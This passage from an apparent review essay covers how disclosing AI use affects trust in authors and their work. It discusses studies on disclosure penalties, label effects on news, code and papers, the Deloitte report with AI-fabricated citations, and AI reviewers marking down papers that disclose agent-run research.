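Suppose again, with invented values, that *b* = 3, *s* = 10 and *r* = 0.2. A solo author would gain 3 − 8 = −5 from disclosing and so stays silent. Each member of a team of four would gain 3 − 2 = 1, so the team discloses. In the full model, *r* also depends on team size. If large teams usually disclose, readers have less reason to suspect a large team that doesn't, which makes silence more attractive. Fourie shows that larger teams still disclose more readily. If readers assume that everybody uses AI, *r* is 1, and the formula implies that disclosure adds no stigma.

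Disclosure of AI use in Fourie's 24 series of working papers rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about one paper in five in the second half of 2026. The evidence doesn't support the prediction about team size. Among 16,300 papers issued since the start of 2023, solo authors disclosed AI use more often than teams of any size. But economists who often write alone may differ from the rest in other ways. When Fourie compared papers by the same economist, no team size differed significantly from solo work.

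Fourie suggests that the predicted pattern might not appear if every author has to agree to a disclosure, because a larger team has more people who might object. The data do rule out a simpler account in which each author independently decides to disclose with the same probability, since disclosure would then rise much faster with team size than it does.

These results rest on less information than the number of papers suggests. A few outlets account for most of the variation in disclosure, so Fourie estimates that it is equivalent to the variation from about three or four equally informative series. A change of custom at one of these outlets could create or hide a pattern, so finding no significant difference between solo and team papers is only weak evidence that team size doesn't matter.

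Fourie is the paper's only author and so, by this model, has the most to lose from disclosing AI use. The paper's first footnote says that Gemini 4 Argon drafted the text, Claude Fable coordinated the revision and edited the text, and GPT-6 Astra helped with code and checks.

### Deloitte's late note

Consulting reports rarely go through a journal or conference with disclosure rules, so readers depend on what the firm tells its client. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, which applies to welfare recipients required to do things such as look for work. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited works that don't exist.

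A welfare academic noticed errors in the report, and a journalist contacted the department on 22 August. Letters that DEWR later released list two non-existent books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them cited on five pages. According to further DEWR correspondence, the report also cited a court case on welfare debts under the number of an unrelated migration case in three places.

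Deloitte told the Department of Finance in a letter on 2 September that it had used AI for two purposes. With DEWR's consent, it had used ChatGPT-based tools to analyse the system's code. At the end of the project, staff had used AI to shorten a summary of the court case and to "complete and format citations". Deloitte confirmed that AI had caused the citation errors, and said that its staff had reviewed the output but missed some of them.

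DEWR objected on 8 September that nobody had told it AI was the cause. It noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Compliance Week's *AI hallucinations in Deloitte Australia report highlight important role for compliance* reported that Deloitte refunded it.

The corrected report, dated 26 September, had a new note about the AI tools in its methodology section. The tools were based on GPT-4o and ran on DEWR's own systems, according to the note as quoted by Accounting Times. The note said they were used for "traceability and documentation gaps", according to the Australian Financial Review article reproduced in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). In its letter to DEWR about the changes, Deloitte said it had added a record of the agreed tools for the technical work, but it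 mentioned no such record for the citations or the court summary.

Readers could therefore learn from the note that AI had helped with the technical analysis, and which model it was, but not that AI had also worked on the references and caused the errors there. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the web page for the report, mentioned only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Although the note was true and fairly specific, someone who read both might well blame the code-analysis tools for the false references and start to doubt the technical findings. Deloitte had traced the errors to a different use of AI.

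It also gave readers little reason to assume that someone had now checked everything. Deloitte's chief executive apologised in October because the firm had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes", as Deloitte (2025) put it in a letter to the department. DEWR replaced the September version with another corrected one on 3 February 2026.

A full statement in July would at least have given readers a reason to look up the citations. Still, many researchers wouldn't have thought this use worth mentioning. Formatting references was among the lowest-rated tasks in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey, and ICLR only recommends disclosing it. But Deloitte's staff had also asked the AI to complete the citations, and a model that lacks the missing details may invent them.

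## How disclosed AI use changes judgments of the person

Some authors don't disclose that they used AI because they expect readers to think less of them. Researchers test that expectation by showing readers the same work and telling only some of them that an AI helped. If the readers who were told give lower ratings, the difference is a *disclosure penalty*. It can apply to the work, as when readers find the same code less readable, or to the person, as when they think its author lazier or less competent.

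Readers can think less of a person for using AI without thinking less of the work. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Rae in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not its label mentioned AI, but thought a creator who had used AI was less qualified and less hard-working. Someone who only wants to know whether to rely on the text can ignore this judgment of the creator, but it may affect whether an author discloses AI use at all.

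### Trust in people who say they used AI

In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments and found in each that people who disclosed AI use were trusted less than people who didn't. The more than 5,000 participants included students, legal analysts and hiring managers. The tasks ranged from writing emails and job applications to estimating tax refunds and designing advertisements.

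*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed AI use, and investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' ads disclosed it. These percentages are hard to compare with other studies' results because a percentage change in an average rating depends on where the rating scale starts.

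Glessmer (2025) recounts that students also had less trust in a professor who had used AI than in one who had used a teaching assistant, so delegation alone does not explain the loss of trust.

Schilke and Reimann explain the penalty by a loss of legitimacy, the sense that someone is acting as they should in their role. They set out the argument in *I Use AI at Work*, an article for the business school EGADE. People expect human skill and ideas from a professor or a designer. Someone who discloses AI use shows that they have departed from this expectation, which would have stayed intact had they said nothing. Behaving as expected earns a person little extra trust and breaking a norm loses them a lot, so credit for honesty doesn't make up for the loss. Three of the experiments, which differed in design, supported this explanation.

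Trust still fell when the researchers tried gentler wordings, such as saying that AI had only helped with proofreading or that a person had reviewed its output. The second wording describes verification, which the trailer on the turtle commit left out, so adding that information to a label may not prevent the loss of trust in the author. The effect also held whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and even when participants already knew about the AI. In that last case, participants learned nothing new about the work from the disclosure, so drawing attention to AI use may itself reduce trust.

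Participants trusted a person who disclosed AI help even less than an AI that did the same task alone, a result that bears directly on co-author labels. If general distrust of AI were the only cause, trust in the pair should have fallen somewhere between trust in the person and trust in the machine. Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that people can't tell whose decisions they are judging when a person and an AI work together, whereas they at least know what they are judging when an AI works alone.

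If blurred roles explain the penalty, a line such as "Co-authored-by: Claude" should do badly, because it indicates that the work was shared but not who did what. A label that specified each contribution should do better, but "AI only helped with proofreading" is fairly clear about roles and didn't remove the penalty. Blurred roles are therefore probably only part of the explanation.

### Judgments of competence and effort

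In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with 4,439 participants on how people judge the ability and motivation of AI users. In one of them, described by Dolan (2025) in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from an AI, help from a human colleague, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the other two groups. The participants didn't see any of the employees' work, so the result shows the reputation of AI users but isn't a disclosure penalty in the strict sense.

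*Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, a 2024 poster on the same project, argued that AI reduces the ability and effort needed to get a result, so observers can't tell how much credit the person deserves and assume it is little.

Some of this reasoning is sound, as an invented example shows. Suppose skilled engineers write clean code 80% of the time and unskilled ones 40%, but with AI help the figures are 90% and 80%. A reviewer who initially thinks an author is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled then sees a clean piece of code. If the author worked alone, the chance that they are skilled rises to 67% (0.8/1.2). If they used AI, it rises only to 53% (0.9/1.7). So the reviewer can think less of the AI user than of the solo author without being prejudiced or thinking less of the code. But help from a coworker should have a similar effect, and Reif and colleagues found that AI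 users were judged more harshly than people who had human help. Perhaps participants assumed that an AI does more of the work than a coworker would.

Some people dislike AI use enough to pay to punish it. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) had participants count emojis in grids for a bonus of up to £1, and most of them could press a button to see an AI's answer. Another 491 people could then spend their own money to destroy these bonuses, with nothing to gain. On average, they destroyed about 10% of the bonus of someone who had no access to the AI and 36% of the bonus of someone who had used it on all five tasks. Every target had a perfect score, so the difference came from how they had achieved it. The median participant destroyed 20% of the bonus of someone who had used the AI on every task, so a minority of harsh punishers pulled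 up the average.

Gai, Hou and Tu (2025) tested a situation closer to reading a labelled commit. They showed 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company the same Python code and told them that a male or female engineer had written it, with or without AI. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that the average rating of the author's competence was 6.80 on an 11-point scale without AI and 6.18 with it. Ratings of the work itself hardly differed (7.02 without AI and 6.90 with it), so the penalty applied almost entirely to the person.

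The drop in rated competence was 0.31 standard deviations (Cohen's *d* = −0.31). If the ratings follow a bell curve, then about 59% of the time, a random reviewer told that the author had worked without AI would give a higher rating than a random reviewer told that the author had used it. With no penalty, the figure would be 50%.

Women lost 0.83 points for using AI and men lost 0.41. Gai told HR Reporter for *'Competence penalty'* that the male engineer "doesn't get penalized for that", but the reported figures show that men were penalized too, though less than women. Reviewers credited women who used AI with 35% of the work and men who used it with 40%. Adjusting for this didn't remove the gender difference in the penalty, so the reasoning in the invented example can't fully explain that difference. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), Acar, Gai and colleagues report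 that older workers also faced a larger penalty.

The gender difference may not hold elsewhere. Reif and colleagues varied the age, sex and occupation of the employees across 384 descriptions and found that the penalty didn't depend on any of the three. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people saw advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They judged doctors who said they used AI to be less warm and less competent than those who said they never did, largely regardless of the doctor's characteristics.

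In Gai's experiment, reviewers who hadn't adopted the company's AI coding tool rated AI users 0.90 points lower, while reviewers who had adopted it did not rate them significantly lower. The drop was 1.79 points when men who didn't use the tool rated women who did. The company had installed the tool on every engineer's device and promoted it for a year, but only 41% had tried it.

### No detectable penalty at Microsoft

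Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, looked for the same penalty where almost everyone uses AI. In October and November 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed four pieces of code. The code's fictitious authors had gender-neutral names and the title of either "Level 1 Engineer", a junior rank, or "Principal Engineer". Each commit message ended with a statement that either AI had helped generate the code or no AI had been involved.

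The AI sentence made no detectable difference. Its estimated effect on a score combining several ratings of the author's competence was −0.034 (*d* = −0.07), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to +0.061. Butler and colleagues calculate that a penalty as large as the one in Gai's experiment would have been about −0.28 on this score, well outside the interval. Reviewers did respond to job titles, rating principal engineers 0.178 higher than junior ones on competence and also giving their code better marks, although the titles were randomly assigned to the code.

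Butler and colleagues attribute the absence of an AI penalty to AI use having become normal. Among their participants, 97.8% used AI to generate code, and most said they would be comfortable with managers and colleagues knowing. Gai similarly found almost no penalty among reviewers who had adopted the coding tool (*d* = −0.02).

It's also possible that many reviewers didn't notice the sentence. The researchers didn't check whether each participant had seen it. Some had, since 28 of 238 optional written comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. If the sentence has no effect when it goes unnoticed, the measured penalty equals the penalty when reviewers noticed it multiplied by the share of reviews in which they did. A penalty of −0.28 would then be measured as −0.13, the edge of the confidence interval, if reviewers noticed the sentence 46% of the time.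 Below that share, the experiment can't rule out a penalty of Gai's size among those who noticed.

It is hard to say whether the true share was higher. The message was short, and the AI sentence took up much of it. But when the survey asked for the author's level, only 48.1% of answers matched the title on the screen. Butler and colleagues think participants took the question as asking how good the author seemed. If many of them instead hadn't looked at the title, they may have missed the AI sentence too.

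The comparison between AI use and seniority also isn't quite even. The author's title stayed at the top of the page, whereas the AI sentence appeared only in the commit message. The question about the author's level also came first in the survey after each review, just before the ratings, so it reminded people of seniority. Nothing reminded them of AI. The experiment is good evidence that a title can affect reviewers, but it's weaker evidence that titles matter more than AI labels. (Eye-tracking studies suggest that programmers look at such information about authors more than they admit.)

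All the participants also worked for one company, which sells an AI coding assistant and employs most of the researchers. They had to email their results to the study's coordinator, and some may not have wanted to mark down AI use in a study by their employer. Butler and colleagues don't claim the result applies to less AI-friendly workplaces.

Even so, normalised use seems the most likely main reason for the result. Gai's reviewers worked for a different company, and those who didn't use the tool reacted strongly to the AI label, so it was easy enough to notice. Reviewers who used the tool saw the same label and didn't react.

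Butler and colleagues also say their data don't reproduce the finding that people trust a person with AI help less than an AI alone, but they couldn't test this because they had no condition in which an AI worked alone. They also didn't test the usual co-author trailer. Their disclosure sentence described AI as assisting a human author, which may sound more modest than naming it as a co-author, and they note that reviewers might react differently to the trailer.

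### Disclosure in advance and exposure afterwards

Someone who stays silent about AI use may avoid the penalty for disclosing it or may get caught. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, exposure by a third party, for example through an AI detector, reduced trust more than disclosure did.

Long, Oyewole and colleagues made a similar comparison for a public institution in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 American adults four real health messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. As far as the researchers knew, people had made these messages. Some participants saw a badge saying that AI had generated or edited the messages. Others saw no badge, but after the last message they read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for messages like these and had decided not to disclose it.

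Early disclosure left trust in the CDC almost unchanged, at −0.01 on a seven-point scale, while late exposure lowered it by 0.51. Long and colleagues report that disclosure reduced trust by 0.18 overall, but this figure averages all three groups that learned of the AI use. Two groups learned early and one late, and (−0.01 − 0.01 − 0.51)/3 is about −0.18, so nearly all of the effect comes from the late-exposure group. Ratings of the CDC's expertise fell by 0.19, but the researchers tested this only for the three groups together. Early disclosure did make the messages less credible, so it lowered judgments of the work rather than trust in the source.

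The late group learned of the AI use and the decision to hide it together, right before rating the CDC. The loss of 0.51 therefore reflects the effect of getting caught deliberately hiding AI use. An author who hadn't thought it worth mentioning might lose less.

These figures give a rough idea of when disclosure is the better choice. If silence does no harm unless someone finds out, disclosure is better when the probability of exposure exceeds the loss from disclosure divided by the loss from exposure. With Long's estimates, that threshold is 0.01/0.51, or about 2%. The estimate for early disclosure is uncertain, however, and the true loss could plausibly be as large as 0.17, which would raise the threshold to about 33%. The threshold is probably higher still for many individuals, since Schilke and Reimann found a clear loss from disclosure itself. The calculation also leaves out the damage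 to the message.

People may have judged the CDC less harshly because they already had an opinion of it. The fact that it is an organisation can't be the whole reason, since Schilke and Reimann found a penalty for investment funds too.

Niszczota and Grützner also compared people who reported their own AI use with people whose use was visible to everyone. Participants destroyed 32% of the bonus of someone who admitted using AI on every task and 36% when the same use was visible, so admitting it may have reduced the penalty slightly. Someone who reported no AI use lost 11.5%, compared with 9.7% for someone whose non-use was visible, which suggests that a few participants didn't believe the denial. The people being judged had to report something, so the experiment doesn't show how participants would have treated silence. Long and colleagues compared a denial with silence and found no significant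 difference in how credible people thought the messages were.

### When the penalty appears

The penalty seems most likely when the judge doesn't use AI for the kind of work in question and expects a person to do it unaided. The evidence on the judge's own use is mixed:

| Study | Judges | Effect of the judges' own AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Schilke and Reimann | Students, professionals and the general public | Frequent use didn't reduce the penalty |
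| Reif and colleagues | People playing hiring managers | Non-users favoured non-users; frequent users favoured AI users |
| Gai and colleagues | Engineers in China | Only reviewers who hadn't adopted the tool penalised AI use |
| Niszczota and Grützner | British adults | Regular users' punishment rose less as AI use increased |
| Butler and colleagues | Microsoft engineers, nearly all AI users | No detectable penalty |

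These results may conflict less than they seem to. Schilke and Reimann asked about AI use in general, whereas Gai compared how users and non-users of a coding tool judged code. Using AI may make people more lenient only towards others who use it for the same purposes. That would fit the study of doctors' advertisements, in which younger participants penalised AI use more, since young adults presumably use AI more than older adults but few use it to practise medicine.

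None of the studies shows that using AI makes people more lenient. The engineers in Gai's study chose whether to adopt the tool, and those who already thought it a crutch were probably less likely to try it. If that explains the whole difference, the penalty could persist even after sceptics have to use AI. The Microsoft result is some evidence against this, since 98% of participants there use AI to write code, and some former sceptics have presumably changed their minds.

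The penalty also depends on the task. In the last of Reif's experiments, AI users seemed a worse fit for manual work such as writing notes by hand, but the penalty disappeared for digital work that clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that Claessens, Veitch and Everett found people object far more to AI in social tasks, where effort shows that someone cares, than in practical ones such as writing code. Gai's reviewers still penalised AI-assisted code, so a suitable task doesn't always remove the penalty.

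Most of these judges also knew almost nothing else about the person. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker among people who already work together. A maintainer who has read hundreds of a colleague's commits has plenty of other evidence of that colleague's skill, so one more co-author trailer should change little. The same trailer could hurt a newcomer more on a first pull request, because the maintainer has much less evidence to judge them by.

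## How an AI label changes judgments of the work

AI labels seldom tell readers how much the AI did, so readers have to guess. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, investigated what people assume about news. In 2023 they showed 1,976 Americans the same 16 stories, half of them true, each under a headline written by either a person or ChatGPT. Participants rated ChatGPT's unlabeled headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human ones on a six-point scale. Adding the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered the ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points, roughly cancelling that advantage.

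The AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines about equally. It also lowered ratings of human-written headlines that the researchers deliberately mislabelled about as much as ratings of headlines written by ChatGPT, so the drop came from the label and not the text. The drop was modest, less than a third of the one caused by a label reading "False".

A second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, tested the reason. Some participants saw the AI label without an explanation, and others first read one of three definitions of it:

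| What participants read about the label | Change in ratings compared with no label |
|---|---|
| No definition | −0.10 |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |
| A journalist chose the topic and AI wrote a first draft | Not significant |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style | Not significant |

The unexplained label carried about the same penalty as the definition in which AI wrote everything, and the two milder definitions removed the penalty. Altay and Gilardi concluded that people assume full automation unless told otherwise. When asked directly, participants who had read no definition partly confirmed this. Of the meanings offered, they agreed most that AI had written the whole article (5.11 on a seven-point scale), but they tended to doubt that it had also chosen the topic (3.29).

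Altay and Gilardi add that people expect a labelled article to have had no human supervision, but their data support this claim less well. Both milder definitions mention a journalist, so participants learned that a professional was involved as well as that the AI had done less. The strongest definition doesn't mention supervision. None of the definitions describes an article that AI wrote entirely and an editor then checked, which would separate the effect of how much the AI did from the effect of human checking. An earlier experiment that Altay and Gilardi describe suggests that verification matters, since readers lost much less trust when they could also see the list of sources the AI had used.

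*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports the same drop in perceived accuracy with a high-quality sample. The drop was smaller when the researchers first drew people's attention to the use of AI in writing, perhaps because someone who already expects AI text learns less from a label.

The penalty may not extend to writing that people don't read for accuracy. In *Know Your Author* (2026), an experiment with short stories, an AI label didn't reliably change readers' ratings, but it made them think the story had taken much less time to create. Readers who thought a story had taken longer also enjoyed it more. The label may therefore slightly reduce enjoyment by suggesting low effort, though enjoying a story may also lead readers to assume it took longer. The experiment wasn't designed to detect small effects.

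### Time spent on labelled code

The engineers in Gai's experiment gave AI-assisted code almost the same marks as other code, but a label can change how people read code even if it doesn't change the mark. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed, but passages in two of the files were marked as the output of "CodeForgeAI", a fictional tool. The label gave a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Some participants saw each passage with the label, and others saw it without.

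Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer, especially when it was complex. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on a 25-line passage and about 5 seconds (a third) longer on six lines with nested conditions. The label made little difference for very short, simple code.

The eye tracker also measured how far reviewers' eyes jumped between resting points. Khojah and colleagues used this distance as a measure of thoroughness, because short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The distance didn't change with the label, so they concluded that reviewers spend more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

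That conclusion relies heavily on one measure. A reviewer who reads a passage twice, or stops to work out what a condition does, may make jumps of the same length as one who reads it once. Khojah and colleagues themselves cite research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. In their own experiment, they planted faults in the files but didn't count how many the reviewers found, so it doesn't show whether the extra time was useful.

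In interviews afterwards, 20 participants said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 had looked for different faults in the labelled passages, depending on their opinion of AI. Those who trusted it expected sound logic and checked for poor style, while those who distrusted it checked the logic. A test manager who trusted AI code more than human code said he paid little attention to it unless he had spare time, but he too spent longer on the labelled passages.

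A game developer explained how an AI label can make the same code look worse. The developer would assume that a person who wrote something strangely complex had a reason for the effort, but the same complexity from an AI just looked strange. Reviewers who think this way could be better at catching needless complexity in AI-labeled code, or they could object to complexity that the problem requires.

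An ordinary co-author trailer might have less effect on reading time because it contains no prompt. Fourteen of the participants used the prompt in the label, either as a specification to check the code against or as an explanation of the code's purpose. Some looked back and forth between the prompt and the code, which probably accounts for part of the extra time.

### Ratings of research papers

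Some readers seem to welcome AI help when they know about it. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar and colleagues recruited 69 people with a background in machine learning to judge abstracts of papers from 2019 to 2022. Each abstract came in three versions: the authors' original, an AI's edit of it, and one the AI wrote from the full paper. The researchers told about half the readers which version they were reading and asked the others to guess. Those who guessed were right 35 times out of 98, barely better than chance, and recognised only 3 of the 33 fully AI-written abstracts.

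Readers who were told how each version was made gave all three higher average ratings, on all five measures, than readers who had to guess. When they saw the versions side by side, the informed readers chose the AI-edited one 55% of the time, while the guessers had no significant preference. Both groups were comparing the same kinds of text, so the preference seems to come from knowing how each version was made.

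Akpinar and colleagues conclude that transparency itself raises trust. Their average trust ratings, on a scale from −2 to +2, allow a less cheerful reading:

| Version | Readers who guessed | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Original | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |

Trust in the AI-written abstracts hardly rose, and they went from the most trusted to the least trusted. The general increase in trust could hide a penalty for full automation. These differences could also be due to chance, since the sample was small and the researchers tested each average against the neutral midpoint instead of comparing the two groups directly.

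The guessers also differed from ordinary readers of an unlabelled abstract, because the researchers had asked them to look for signs of AI. Their comments show that they did so, for example in clumsy phrasing, while the informed readers wrote more about missing results. The experiment therefore compares readers who knew the origin with readers who had been made suspicious, and suspicion may have lowered the guessers' ratings.

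The AI-written abstracts came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, so readers might rate a current model's differently.

Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a whole paper, and Leysen and colleagues know of no such test. They ran one with AI reviewers instead. AI reviews are beginning to count in decisions about papers. At the AI conference AAAI-26, the people making those decisions saw an AI-generated review of each of the 22,977 fully reviewed submissions.

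Leysen and colleagues took 150 submissions to ICLR 2027 and replaced only the text of the AI-use section, with statements modelled on real ones. Five of the six reviewers were language models from Anthropic and Google. The other was Jev, a model that gives a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Between them they produced 23,652 reviews, rating each paper from 0 to 10 in steps of two. The table compares each statement with one reporting no AI use:

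| Statement | What the AI did | Change in average rating | Reviewers with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Checked grammar and polished the text | −0.07 to +0.13 | 0 of 6 |
| Code | Also wrote code, which the authors reviewed and ran | −0.03 to +0.09 | 0 of 4 |
| Research help | Also gave feedback on the design and helped to analyse the results | −0.05 to +0.05 | 0 of 4 |
| Agent | Planned and ran the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the paper, with the authors reviewing each step | −0.48 to +0.03 | 3 of 6 |
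| AI author | Did everything, including the ideas | −4.12 to −0.22 | 6 of 6 |

The results for assistance are fairly reassuring, because the confidence intervals rule out an average drop of more than 0.21 points. For the agent statement, Gemini 4 Argon, the newest Google model in the test, showed the largest drop. When asked for only a rating, it lowered its ratings of 44 papers and raised its ratings of 8.

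The agent penalty was smaller in all five language models when they wrote a review before rating a paper than when they rated it directly. Gemini 3.8 Flash took off 4.12 points for the AI author statement when it rated papers directly, but only 0.51 after writing a review. Writing about a paper's strengths and weaknesses may give its content more influence on the rating, though Leysen and colleagues didn't test why the two settings differed.

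The statements differ in accountability as well as in the amount of AI work. Of those reporting AI use, only the AI author statement doesn't say that the authors take responsibility, so the drop could partly reflect that omission. The agent statement says they take responsibility and mentions human review of every step, but three reviewers still marked it down.

Leysen and colleagues call the drop a bias because the reviewers gave an identical paper a lower rating without checking its code or data. They argue that reviewers who doubt the work should examine it more closely instead. That is good advice for a reviewer who can inspect everything, but one who sees only the paper has to estimate how likely it is to contain hidden mistakes, and the way the experiments were run might be relevant evidence. A somewhat lower rating is reasonable only if experiments run by agents fail more often in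 ways that the paper doesn't reveal.

### From a lower rating to a rejection

Under the agent statement, Jev's most likely rating fell by an average of 0.11 across 150 papers. Because ratings come in steps of two, this is roughly equivalent to eight papers losing one step each and the rest staying where they were (8 × 2/150 ≈ 0.11). Whether the drop changes the decision on those eight papers depends on how close they are to the acceptance boundary.

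Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer rated 150 papers and the top 41 were accepted, based on ICLR's 2026 acceptance rate of 27.4%. They then added the agent statement to one accepted paper at a time, while all the others reported no AI use. Many papers share the same rating, so an accepted paper whose rating drops one step can end up tied with rejected ones. In one run with Jev, six of the 41 accepted papers lost their places.

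Some papers would have lost their places anyway, because AI reviewers don't always give the same paper the same rating twice. Leysen and colleagues therefore also had the accepted papers reviewed again with the statement unchanged, and subtracted the rejections this caused. For the settings with a significant drop in ratings, the agent statement alone accounted for these additional rejections:

| Reviewer | Average drop in rating | Additional rejections (percentage points) |
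|---|---|---|
| Jev, most likely rating | 0.11 | 13 |
| Argon, rating alone | 0.48 | 16 |
| Argon, after a review | 0.32 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, rating alone | 0.19 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, after a review | 0.13 | 10 (not significant after correction) |

The size of the drop in ratings is a poor guide to the number of rejections. When both models gave only a rating, Sonnet's average drop was less than half of Argon's, but slightly more papers lost their places under Sonnet. The number of rejections depends more on how many accepted papers are just above the boundary and whether those papers' ratings fall.

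A finer scale can make this much worse. Averaging Jev's probabilities gives an expected rating, such as 7.3, which no real review form allows. The agent statement lowered this rating for 144 of the 150 papers, by 0.44 points on average. Papers near the acceptance boundary differed only slightly on this scale, so even a small drop moved most accepted papers below it, and rejections rose by 77 percentage points.

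The simulation shows what happens when only one paper discloses AI use. If every paper disclosed the same use and lost the same number of points, the ranking wouldn't change. Real conferences also combine several reviews, and a person usually makes the decision, so one AI reviewer's penalty would often matter less.

An author who fears the penalty can choose a vaguer wording without lying. Leysen and colleagues took their 150 papers from the 160 submissions whose AI-use sections they had read, and sorted those sections by the most that the AI had done. Besides the 24 that described largely independent research by an AI, 61 reported help with writing, 37 with code and 37 with the research. (The remaining paper used AI only as part of its method.)

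Many wordings fit more than one of these levels. "Assist with writing this paper" could mean correcting the grammar or helping with the research behind it. "Data generation" doesn't specify which data the AI produced or for what purpose, and "research development" could cover almost anything. Leysen and colleagues assigned each ambiguous statement to the lowest level it could fit, so 24 is probably an undercount.

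Even among the statements that describe agents, most present the AI as helping the authors, and some that mention experiments say it "helped" run them. A few are plainer, such as one saying the AI "executed the runs on the authors' hardware". The agent statement in the experiment resembles these few, so most real authors may face a smaller penalty than the experiment found. Authors have a reason to keep the vague wording, since the tested statement about research help brought no penalty.

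### Trust in unlabelled work

Labels on some items may also change what readers think of the rest. In a 2020 study of fact-check warnings, Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people believe the unmarked ones slightly more, presumably because some readers took the missing warning as a sign that a headline had passed a check. They called this the *implied truth effect*.

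Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested for the same effect with AI labels. In April 2025 they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts with images, six of which AI had generated or altered, and asked whether the events in the images had really happened. Some participants saw labels on three of the six AI images. On a 0-to-1 scale, a label lowered belief in the image by about 0.09, and seeing labels raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

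A small increase can add up, because unlabelled items usually outnumber labelled ones. If a share *p* of the items has a label, belief in the whole set changes by about

0.019(1 − *p*) − 0.091*p*,

which is positive whenever *p* is below 17%. On these figures, labelling only a few items would make people more trusting overall. The formula assumes that the effect on unlabelled items stays the same as labels become rarer, however, and it would presumably shrink.

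Extra trust in unlabelled items can be correct. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a significant increase in belief only for authentic photographs (0.024), which deserve it. The increase for unlabelled AI images was 0.011 and not significant, but the experiment was too small to establish that the two increases differ.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the United States and Europe 24 posts that paired true and false claims with both human-made and AI-generated images. Participants who saw AI labels were better at rejecting false claims with AI images, but they also believed fewer true claims with AI images and more false claims with human-made ones. They seem to have treated the label as a sign that a claim was false, and its absence as a sign that it was true.

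Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though they were supposed to help. The researchers' measure of this ability fell from 0.47 to 0.41, where 0 is chance. For someone with no leaning towards either answer, that means being right 58% of the time instead of 59%.

Two larger sets of results differ on how labelling some content affects judgments of the rest. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic. In *It Works When It Works*, the total effect on unlabelled AI images was close to zero, apparently because two reactions cancelled out. Seeing labelled images suggested to people that the others were human-made, but also made them more sceptical of images in general.

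Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either of their experiments. Their second estimate was +0.04 on a six-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to +0.11. The upper end equals 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the result is compatible with an effect as large as the one Pawelczyk and colleagues measured. This null result therefore isn't strong evidence that text differs from images, though the two may differ.

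None of these experiments on unlabelled items used code or research papers. The implied truth effect should be strongest where readers expect every AI-assisted item to have a label, as in a project that requires disclosure. Khojah and colleagues told participants to imagine working at a company that required disclosure, which gave them a reason to think people had written the unlabelled code. No group reviewed code without that requirement, so we can't tell from the experiment whether reviewers took longer than usual on labelled code or less time than usual on unlabelled code. If they took less time on unlabelled code, the labels could have drawn their attention away from its faults.

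Readers who don't expect labels may form their own suspicions about AI use. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. In 4.4% of the reviews, the reviewer said they suspected AI had written the book. The figure was 35.1% (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI, and 5.7% even for gardening books, where reviewers pointed to AI-generated pictures and authors who didn't seem to exist.

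Reviewers who suspected AI complained more about shallow content than other critics did. Some had specific evidence, such as text that looked like pasted chatbot answers. Others used "AI-generated" just as an insult for formulaic writing, so their low opinion of the book probably came before the suspicion.

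## Whether an AI label predicts reliability

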